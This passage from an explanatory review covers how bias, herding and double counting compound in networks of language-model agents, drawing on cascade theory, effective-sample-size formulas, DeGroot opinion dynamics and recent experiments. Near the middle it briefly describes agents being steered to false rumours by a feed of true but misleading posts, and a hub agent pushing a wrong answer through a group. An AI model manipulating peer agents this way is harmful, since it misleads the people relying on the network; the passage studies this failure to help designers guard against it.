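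Li and colleagues measure bias with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when all three people get the same probability. Their printed formula divides by the number of options minus one, but their worked examples divide by the number of options. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.40 by the formula and 0.267 in the example. The published averages fit the divisor used in the worked examples. The discrepancy doesn't affect the gain per hop, because the divisor cancels. With three options, the index depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, so the table below gives that gap in percentage points.

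| Model | Gap, first agent | Gap, fourth agent | Gain, hop 1 | Gain, hop 2 | Gain, hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 23 | 29 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 22 | 18 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 24 | 1.45 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
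| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Step-1-flash | 10 | 13 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

The gap widened for seven of the eight models, and for most of them the first hop widened it more than the other two. This looks more like levelling off than unchecked growth. With GPT-4o, the gap also seemed to level off in a longer test, in which Li and colleagues joined four blocks of agents end to end. It rose from 10 points at the first agent to 20 after the first block, then was 24, 23 and 24 after the next three. They describe the growth as steep and sustained, which fits GLM-4v (21 points to 54) better than GPT-4o.

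Giving the agents professions, such as doctor and lawyer, did not stop the gap from growing. Changing the third agent's task to assessing the earlier judgements had more effect, reducing DeepSeek-V3's gap from 22 points to 14, lower than at the start of the chain. A summariser then raised the gap back to 22, probably because the summariser also saw the first two agents' reasons.

The experiments also covered three layouts that branch and merge. In the parallel layout, four agents with assigned professions read a judge's reasoning, and a summariser combined their views. With GPT-4o, the four agents' average gap was 16 points and the summariser's was 22. The four agreed partly because they had all read the same judge's reasoning, and the summariser seems to have treated their agreement as extra support. With DeepSeek-R1, the summariser was more moderate than the views it received. For six of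 the eight models, the gap grew most in the "spindle", a layout of seven agents with two summarisers. It usually grew slightly more in the fully connected layout than in the parallel one, which has the same agents but fewer links. Mixing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini gave a growth rate between those of the two models.

A wider gap does not necessarily mean more bias. In the kidney scenario, the candidates are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and a preference for the youngest can be based on how long each is likely to benefit. The index counts any departure from equal odds as bias, whatever the reason. It also does not measure direction, so a chain's score would stay the same if an equally strong preference moved from one candidate to another. In one published transcript about choosing a date, the fourth agent gave the three people almost equal probabilities because it had answered a question about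 insurance claims, and the index would score this mistake as a reduction in bias. The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender. A tally of a DeepSeek-V3 chain's final choices, which favoured younger people, women and Black people, is better evidence of a consistent preference.

The experiment does show that confidence rose along the chain even though no agent had learned anything new about the candidates. All eight models in the table were released in January 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

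### Chains that stop using their own evidence

Agents that pass on only a verdict create a different problem, even if they are all unbiased and have good judgement. An agent can find itself in a position where it does best to follow those ahead of it, whatever its own information. Banerjee modelled this herding in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call it an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*.

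Suppose the agents whose private evidence is right 70% of the time announce "yes" or "no" in turn, each after hearing all the earlier announcements. The first agent follows its evidence and announces, say, "yes". If the second agent's evidence also favours "yes", it agrees. If it favours "no", the two weights of 0.85 cancel, and the agent flips a coin.

Suppose the first two agents have both said "yes". The third agent can give the first announcement its full weight of 0.85. The second is worth less because it may have come from the coin flip. An agent in that position says "yes" 85% of the time if the claim is true and 65% of the time if it is false, so the weight is log(0.85/0.65), or 0.27. Together the announcements come to 1.12, which outweighs any contrary evidence the third agent has, so it says "yes" regardless. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third and faces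 the same sum of 1.12, as does every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, the second must have followed its own evidence, so their announcements cancel and the third agent decides as if it were first. For each pair, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. The remaining 21% of pairs split, and the process restarts with the next pair. Eventually 59.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%, of chains lock on to the right answer and about 25% on to the wrong one. Over 95% have locked by the fourth agent.

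An endless chain is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority vote of three independent agents and 84% for a vote of five. A chain of a thousand agents may use only two of its thousand pieces of evidence. The 75% figure assumes that undecided agents flip a coin. If they follow their own evidence instead, the chain locks on to the right answer 84.5% of the time, slightly more often than the panel of five. Undecided agents are no less accurate under this rule, because both answers look equally likely to them, and their announcements give later agents more information.

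These cascades are also easy to break. A careful observer's belief stays at log-odds of 1.12, or 75%, however long the run of agreement. One public report of "no" from a 70% source lowers it to 0.27, and the next agent with contrary evidence will dissent. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can reverse suddenly.

### Agents that take every choice at face value

The agents above know that the later members of a long queue were only following those before them. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, study agents that don't know this and treat each earlier agent's choice as if it were based only on that agent's private evidence. In the yes-or-no example, they make the same choices as before, so they are right equally often. But after ten announcements of "yes" in a row, they count all ten as independent evidence and become 99.98%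 confident, when only 75% confidence is justified. A network that requests a human check whenever confidence is below 95% would not request one here.

Careful agents avoid the cascade if they pass on exact beliefs instead of verdicts. Each agent adds the log-odds from its own evidence to its predecessor's log-odds, which already include all the earlier evidence. With enough agents, the chain is almost always right. Naive agents do much worse with the same messages because they add the stated beliefs of all their predecessors. The second agent's belief includes the first agent's evidence once, the third's includes it twice (directly and through the second), the fourth's four times, and the tenth's 256 times.

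At that point the first agent's evidence weighs as much as that of the nine others combined, so it determines the chain's answer unless the evidence of all nine points the other way. A long chain like this is right about 70% of the time, the same as a single agent working alone, but it is almost certain of its answer whether it is right or wrong. *Rational and Naive Herding*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that such agents can be worse off on average for having observed others. Here, any agent that acts on its confidence is worse off on average, because alone it would have known that it had a 30% chance of error.

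Avoiding this takes more than general caution. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a later result by Eyster and Rabin that rational agents should imitate only to a limited degree and often move away from what some predecessors did. Suppose two agents each read a first agent's report and then state their own beliefs. A fourth agent that hears all three should add the two later beliefs and subtract the first report, because both beliefs already include it.

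Language models probably do not subtract the influence of the first opinions from the later ones, so they count the first opinions more than once. Li and colleagues tested chains of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in which each agent read either all the earlier opinions or only the last one. Preferences grew stronger in both versions, and more so with the full history, as expected if agents count the first opinions repeatedly.

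## Counting how much independent evidence the agents hold

Double counting can happen even without a long chain. If one agent is right 70% of the time and four others copy its "yes", the shared answer is still right only 70% of the time. An orchestrator that treats the five reports as independent will be 98.6% confident in it.

Confidence of this kind can be worse than having no opinion. The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of stated probabilities, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. For the copied answer, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, stating 50%, which expresses no opinion, gives 0.25, and the orchestrator's 98.6% gives 0.29.

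### The effective number of reports

Most reports in a network are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Their effective number is how many fully independent reports would carry as much information. For k equally reliable reports:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if one agent's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two errors are always equal. To derive the formula, suppose each estimate has error variance v. The average of k estimates then has variance v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, and the average of n independent ones has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

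Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8 independent agents, and a hundred are worth 1.98. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of agents is worth more than 2 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, ten agents are worth only 5.3 independent ones, and the limit is 10.

An error that all the agents share on one question acts as a bias on that question. Over many questions, the shared errors may go in either direction equally often, so a test that measures only overall bias would not detect them.

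For a yes-or-no claim, ρ depends on how often two agents are wrong together. If each is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions. With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 19.5% and both are right on 59.5%, so when they agree, they are right 75% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. Their agreement has a weight of 1.12 in log-odds, which is 1.32 times the weight of one report and close to the 1.33 the formula gives. The match is not always this close, but the formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated in every pair.

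### Why the reports do not reveal their origin

An orchestrator cannot work out ρ from the agents' answers to one question alone. Bara proves this with two agents that are each right 70% of the time and both answer "yes". The orchestrator should be 70% confident in that answer if one agent copied the other, and 84.5% confident if they worked independently. Any rule based only on the answers must give the same confidence in both cases. The best compromise is 77%, which is about seven points off either way.

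To choose between the two figures, the orchestrator has to know each report's evidence root, the original observation or document it ultimately comes from. A second report from the same root is still useful because its reader may catch something the first misread. But adding readers can only average out misreadings. If the document itself is wrong, they all repeat its error, and if they run on the same model, they may also misread it in the same way.

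Bara measured these effects with a small language model that read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo stated one segment's revenue outright and gave the other two as a percentage and a growth rate, so the model had to calculate the total. The memos' figures also differed randomly from the companies' true revenue. A program then combined the model's reports into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

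With one report per company, the program's interval contained the true figure for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 reports on the same memo, it contained the true figure for only 26.3%. The program treated the reports as independent and narrowed the interval accordingly, but averaging them had barely improved accuracy. Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and spread them over more memos. The same program's interval contained the true figure for 40.0% of companies with one memo and 92.7% with sixteen, which matched the result for a program that knew which reports shared a memo.

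The second program took into account which reports shared a memo, but its coverage still fell as low as 85% as the number of reports on a single memo grew, because it treated the model's errors in each reading of the memo as independent. The errors of repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. Adding the memo's own error brings the total correlation between two reports to about 0.81, which makes 32 reports worth 1.22 independent ones. This matches the measured errors, since the variance of the average report fell only from 9,177 with one report to 7,510 with 32, a ratio of 1.22.

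Once Bara allowed for correlated misreadings, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated its parameters on separate data. The experiment used one small model and one kind of artificial document, so the 0.719 figure may not hold for other models or documents.

Discarding reports that look alike is a poor substitute for knowing their sources. Bara had a program sort sets of four reports into groups by the similarity of their explanations. Rewording the explanations without changing the estimates changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while raising the number of memos behind the reports from one to four changed it by 0.04. Bara designed the wordings so that similarity would not indicate origin, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort, but agents in a network that keeps provenance records can look up the sources.

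### The cost of discounting too much

A simple remedy for double counting is to tell the agent to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using questions with six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models exactly how the reports arose, so each question had one correct probability.

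The table shows how much evidence the reports provided and how much error an agent would make by following each of two simple rules perfectly. The error is the average squared distance from the correct probability. The column for six agreeing reports assumes that the claim starts at even odds.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct belief if all six agree | Error from counting all six | Error from counting each source once |
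|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 97.6% | 0 | 0.0447 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | 0.0092 | 0.0235 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | 0.0209 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 77.5% | 0.0296 | 0 |

When the reports are copies, an agent that counts all six is 97.6% confident but should be only 77.5% confident. When they are independent, an agent that counts each source once is underconfident, at 77.5% instead of 97.6%. Counting every report does less damage at correlations up to 0.3, and counting each source once does less damage at correlations of 0.6 or higher.

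Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities without any help. Shao and colleagues then told them to use only the earliest report from each source. On the 744 questions with independent reports, both models always followed this instruction, and their error rose from almost zero to 0.044. Even a perfect reasoner averages a Brier score of 0.133 on these questions, so the instruction made the two models' scores about a third worse.

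The same instruction helped weaker models in some conditions. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to over-count, giving three identical reports from one source the weight of 2.9 reports instead of 1. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when reports from a source were copies and by 0.010 when their correlation was 0.6, but increased it by 0.007 at a correlation of 0.3 and by 0.030 at 0. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the probability it started with. With the instruction, its error on independent reports fell by 0.014, even though it hardly ever gave the answer the instruction called for.

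A designer who checks only whether an agent obeys such an instruction would approve it for Opus and Sol, even though it harmed them, and reject it for Luna. Designers can avoid this mistake by comparing Brier scores with and without the instruction on questions with known answers.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note without numbers. It told the agent that a copy adds nothing, that other reports from the same source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. At worst, the note increased a model's error by 0.0002. It also had less effect than the strict rule for Haiku on highly dependent reports and for Luna on independent ones.

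Some of the strict rule's added error comes from keeping only each source's first report. If an agent instead takes the majority of each source's three reports and counts that once, the errors for the four rows of the table are 0.0188, 0.0052, 0.0012 and 0. Once the correlation reaches 0.3, this rule has a lower error than counting all six reports. The researchers calculated these errors and did not test whether models can follow the rule.

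Correlations in real networks are seldom known as precisely as these prompts stated them. Follow-up prompts described the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures. Opus and Sol had both matched the correct probability on all 998 questions when given the figures, but with only the verbal description, Opus matched it on 319 and Sol on 435.

### Copied news and shared feeds

Agents that search the web find copied text that no orchestrator created. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles' copies.

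The researchers then gave models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence besides the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten reprints than with three, perhaps because so much repetition looked odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

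A note explaining that all the reprints came from one wire story made no clear difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to it. It accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note, and none after three reprints with the note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Three copies of a story provide no more evidence than one, so Gemini should have responded to the reprints with the note as it did to a single report. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

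Removing the copies before the model sees them worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing each of four models only one report per detected group of copies reduced its acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and of true claims by at most 4.2 points. This method still relies on the model to judge the claim. A simpler rule, which accepted any claim from two apparently separate groups, let through 57% of the copied false claims. The copy detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

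The detector also depended on wording. It recognised none of 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. A test that compared the names, numbers and quotations in two articles caught 91% of these rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a common source and expanded with their own details. Neither test can help when two sources agree on a lie without copying each other.

Evidence that agents share openly can still mislead them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had five copies of a model read the same social-media feed. Every post was true, but together they suggested a rumour that none of them established. In one feed about a siege in a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and most of the copies concluded that there were 13 hostages.

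Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65% of such rumours when they worked alone. A majority vote of the five analysts still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect better, since under it a majority vote is less accurate than a single member when members are usually wrong. A judge model that read the feed and all five analysts' reasoning accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The judge could have noticed the missing step, but it had no evidence that the analysts lacked, and it also read their confident explanations.

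### Whether mixing models restores independence

If agents share errors because they run on the same model, using models from different developers might make their errors independent. Asking one model repeatedly adds little independent evidence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and finds that a majority vote of three such answers reduced losses by only 0.001.

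Mixing different models lowers the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from one model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.08 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65. At a correlation of 0.591, adding more models could not raise this above about 1.7.

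Panels of models that grade other models' work lose less independent evidence, but still a great deal. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict carried only about a third of the evidence that ten independent judges would have provided.

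Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of correlated errors in the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On the public leaderboard Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

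Having the same developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the developers differ. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across developers. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, more than twice the effect of a shared developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller effect than a shared developer. Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of the pattern, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. If the pattern is real and has continued, today's strongest models may share more errors than the ones Kim and colleagues studied.

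Even a correct average correlation can make a mixed panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 15 leading models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on one set of questions. Under a standard statistical model with that correlation, all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of the questions. They were all wrong on 3.3%, or 16 of 480. The gap remained when the panel had only one model from each developer. There seem to be some questions that nearly every model gets wrong, and the panel's agreement is most misleading on those.

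Developers also give their models different habits, which mixing models from several developers might offset. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers for tendencies such as flattery and false balance. The developers ranked similarly on most tests, although models from the same developer often differed as much as the developers did. A network built on one developer's models could therefore repeat the same bias at every step. Mixing can offset a bias only if the developers differ on it, and their average overconfidence scores were nearly the same, between 1.85 and 1.98 on a five-point scale. Bosnjakovic does not present mixing developers as an established remedy.

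Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, reports that mixing models weakened the spread of preferences for ways of answering, such as working step by step, between three agents that evaluated each other's work. Liu's measure of this spread equals 1 when the agents do not influence each other. It was 1.402 for three agents on one model and 1.296 for a mixture of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. But other versions of the single-model group scored from 1.299 to 1.498, depending partly on the instructions to the evaluators. Giving copies of one model different instructions may therefore weaken the spread as much as mixing models. The measure also counts any change in preference, whether or not it makes the answers worse.

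The strongest results in favour of mixing models concern accuracy. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixed groups of four or more agents beat the best single-model group of the same size on a formal logic test, by as much as 14.28 percentage points with eight agents. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) reports 72.4% accuracy for a mixed group on questions about images, compared with 70.2% for the best single-model group. The difference is only 11 questions out of 500, and the single-model group also collaborated in a different way.

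Other results are less favourable to mixing models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and outvoted the correct one. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that assigning different models to different roles did not remove shared failures in code generation, hiring and peer review. In the debates in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups mostly scored between the worst and best single-model groups, much as Li and colleagues' mixed chain fell between its two component models.

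These results conflict less than they seem to, because mixing changes the average quality of the agents as well as the correlation between them. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity without bias, and an orchestrator takes the plain average. Let s be the weaker model's typical error divided by the better model's. The average beats the better model only if:

s² + 2ρs < 3

If two models' errors are independent, averaging their answers with equal weight beats using the better model alone as long as the weaker model's typical error is less than 73% larger. On the Fermi problems, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, the limit is 24%. Mixing models of similar quality can therefore improve accuracy, but adding much weaker models to a strong one usually will not, unless the orchestrator gives them less weight.

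Questions of value may be different. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), mixing models substantially reduced the tendency of simulated stakeholders to converge on one view of a policy. Earlier work cited in the paper found no such effect on questions with a correct answer. On questions of value, a wider range of views is useful even if it does not make any answer more accurate.

On questions of fact, adding new evidence can help more than adding new models. In Bara's experiment, any number of reports from one model on one memo were worth at most 1.23 independent reports. If a mixture of models had made the misreadings completely independent, which no study here achieved, the memo's own error would still have limited the total to about 3 independent reports. Sixteen separate memos, all read by the same small model, gave nearly the coverage expected of sixteen independent reports.

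## Calculating who moves the group when agents answer each other

In a chain, a claim travels one way, but when agents discuss a question over several rounds, an agent's error can come back to it in a peer's answer and can reach a third agent by several routes. DeGroot's 1974 model adds up the influence along all these routes to calculate how much each agent contributes to the group's final belief.

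### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's model each agent holds a number, such as an estimate or a probability. In every round it replaces this number with a weighted average of its own and its peers' latest numbers:

new belief of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives to j) × (current belief of j)

Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Suppose three agents estimate what share of a company's invoices contain mistakes. One of them, the hub, talks to both of the others, A and B, who do not hear each other:

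| | Weight on the hub | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If every agent can hear every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent keeps part of its own belief, the group always ends in agreement. Without the second condition, two agents that copy each other would swap beliefs forever. The agreed belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and an agent's influence weight is the weight its starting belief has in that average.

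The more that influential agents listen to an agent, the more influence it has. Each listener, including the agent itself, contributes its own influence weight times the weight it gives the agent, and the sum of these contributions is the agent's influence weight. Suppose the hub's influence weight is h and each of the other two agents has influence weight a. The hub gives A a weight of 0.25 and A gives itself 0.5, so a = 0.25h + 0.5a, which simplifies to a = 0.5h. The three influence weights add up to 1, so the hub has 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each.

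If the hub starts 0.10 too high and the others start exactly right, the group ends 0.05 too high. The same error in A's starting estimate would move the group by only 0.025.

An average always falls within the range of the numbers that go into it, so plain averaging can spread a bias but never pushes any agent beyond the largest bias present at the start. The average error across agents can still rise. In the example, it grows from 0.033 to 0.05 because the hub is one of the three agents but has half of the influence.

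A bias can grow past the starting range only if something is added to the averaging, most simply a shift in the same direction every round. If the hub raises its estimate by 0.02 each time it speaks, the group's estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 per round for as long as the discussion lasts.

### Hearing the same opinion again

Nothing in the example makes the hub more accurate than A or B. If the three have equally reliable and independent estimates, the best group estimate gives each a third of the weight. The hub gets half because the agents don't correct for repeated information. After the first round, A's belief already includes the hub's starting estimate and the hub's includes A's, yet both keep averaging as though the latest message were new.

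DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call this failure persuasion bias in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003). They show that it makes an agent's influence depend on both its accuracy and how well connected it is.

Repetition does more damage when agents add evidence instead of averaging it. Suppose the hub has one piece of evidence for a yes-or-no claim, worth 0.85 in log-odds, and A and B have none. In each round, every agent adds the log-odds its peers have just stated to its own. After one round all three are at 0.85, or 70%, which is correct. After two rounds the hub is at 2.54 (93%), and after three it is at 5.93 (99.7%), with A and B at 98.6%. Three agents that answer each other become this confident in three rounds, whereas the naive agents in a chain needed a long line of predecessors.

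### When a larger group is more accurate

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) gave every agent in DeGroot's model an independent noisy signal about a true value. As the group grows, all opinions converge to the truth if and only if the influence weight of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero.

A hub with many agents around it fails this test. Suppose each outer agent splits its weight evenly between itself and the hub, and the hub keeps half its own belief and divides the other half evenly among the outer agents. The hub's influence weight is then 0.5 no matter how many outer agents there are. The effective number of reports (here, 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights) is 2.7 with two outer agents and 3.6 with ten, and it never reaches 4.

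A small prominent group can obstruct learning, just as a single hub can. Quick agreement also doesn't mean that the agents have used their evidence well. In a short version of the paper, Jackson and Golub (2020) write that whether agents converge to the truth is unrelated to how quickly they approach consensus.

The theorem applies to noise, not to a bias that all the agents share. If every agent starts with a bias of 0.10, the group ends with a bias of 0.10 whatever its size and layout, because the influence weights add up to 1.

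### Agents that hold on to their evidence

DeGroot's agents remember their private evidence only through their current belief, which their peers gradually overwrite. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a version in which each agent keeps returning to its starting belief:

new belief = (1 − s) × own starting belief + s × weighted average of current beliefs

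Here s is the agent's openness to the discussion. With s = 1, this is DeGroot's model. With s = 0.5 and the same three agents, a hub that starts 0.10 too high ends 0.075 too high, and A and B end 0.025 too high. The average bias is 0.042, compared with 0.05 in DeGroot's model. The agents also still disagree at the end, so an observer can see that their evidence differs.

At the other extreme, an agent may never update. If only one agent in DeGroot's model does this, it has an influence weight of 1, and every agent it can reach, directly or through others, ends up at its view, right or wrong. If the hub stays at an error of 0.10, the errors of A and B go from 0 to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, approaching 0.10. If A is the stubborn one instead, the hub and B also end up at A's view, but more slowly. If A and B held on to their private evidence with s = 0.5, their errors would stop at 0.033, a third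 of the way to the stubborn hub's.

### Whether language models average

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's model directly in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They ran discussions among 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. Each agent started for, neutral or against, and its prompt told it how much weight to give itself and its neighbours. After 80 rounds the agents had mostly reached agreement, but DeGroot's model, using those weights, predicted the final position (for, neutral or against) correctly only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Discussions of Bitcoin tended to turn against it even when most agents began in favour, and discussions of veganism tended to turn in its favour.

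The averaging model did predict how quickly the agents agreed. Under repeated averaging, disagreement eventually shrinks each round by a constant factor, which is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, ignoring signs. In the three-agent example this factor is 0.5, so disagreement halves each round. The time the language models took to halve their disagreement closely matched the calculated time.

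A small bias in every round toward what the agents learned in training would explain both results. Suppose each agent gives 95% of its weight to DeGroot's average and 5% to the view of the topic it acquired in training. The agents then converge nearly as fast as in DeGroot's model. The starting opinions keep 86% of their weight after three rounds but only 1.7% (0.95⁸⁰) after 80, and the view from training has the rest. Influence weights may therefore be a fair guide only to short discussions, at least on topics where the language model has a view of its own.

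Averaging fits better where the model has no such view. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents private numerical signals about an unknown quantity, in a set-up where the agents partly kept their starting beliefs. The group's estimate followed the influence-weighted average of the signals with a slope of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match), and that average accounted for 74% of the variation in the estimate.

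### Who could be heard and who was read

The influence weights that fit in that experiment came from the messages each agent was shown, which were fewer than those it could access through the network. Liu and colleagues model the limit on how much an agent can take in from its context as an attention width. Each agent scores its sources by how much it hears from them and how central they are. With a narrow width, its attention goes almost entirely to the top-scoring source, while a wide one spreads attention evenly across sources.

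Suppose attention is so narrow that each agent listens only to its top source. If that source is the same hub for every other agent, and the hub's top source is one of those agents, the hub and that agent each end up with half the influence, so the effective number of reports is 2. Liu and colleagues prove that with somewhat wider attention, the effective number can still be no more than 8, whether the group has twenty agents or twenty thousand. Even wide attention doesn't guarantee that all the reports count fully. When listening is mutual, they do only if every agent hears the same number of others.

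The experiment used 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on hidden-profile problems, in which each agent holds a different clue. The hub confidently promoted a wrong answer. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points, and by 61 points in a 16-agent version of the party game Werewolf. Without the misleading hub, narrow attention did not cause the collapse. With a rule that reduced attention to sources many agents were already reading, accuracy rose from 10% to 61% during the hidden-profile discussion, but only from 5% to 18% in Werewolf.

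The researchers set the attention width themselves by choosing which peers' messages went into each prompt. Their results therefore apply to any system that routes messages mainly from its most prominent agents, but they do not measure how narrowly a language model attends to a long prompt containing everyone's messages.

The most prominent agents are not necessarily the most reliable. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used a 100-agent testbed in which a program proposed peers to each agent, and the agent decided how much to communicate with them. The program proposed prominent types of agent more often. When the agents differed only in strength, the stronger models generally became more central. When they differed in role, agents prompted to explain answers became more influential than agents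 prompted to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the explainers on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and followed answers to 50 questions through five rounds. They report that false claims from central agents reached a larger part of the network, while those from agents at the edge often didn't spread beyond them. True claims from central agents also spread further. DeGroot's model predicts this, but the published curves compare networks with reliable central agents to networks with unreliable ones. These networks differ in the agents they contain as well as in where errors start, so the curves can't show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

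### A minority that never changes its mind

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, measured how much stubborn agents shift opinions in a group of 50 copies of Llama 3.2. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Between zero and ten stubborn agents stayed at +2 throughout, and the remaining neutral agents started at −1, 0 or +1. In each of ten rounds, every agent read every other agent's opinion and reasons, and the neutral agents could then move by at most one step.

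The table shows how far the neutral agents moved on average. The first column of results is the researchers' own comparison, a Friedkin-Johnsen model with s = 0.5. The second is calculated from DeGroot's model after ten rounds, assuming each neutral agent weights all the others equally.

| Fixed agents | Friedkin-Johnsen | DeGroot | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
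|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

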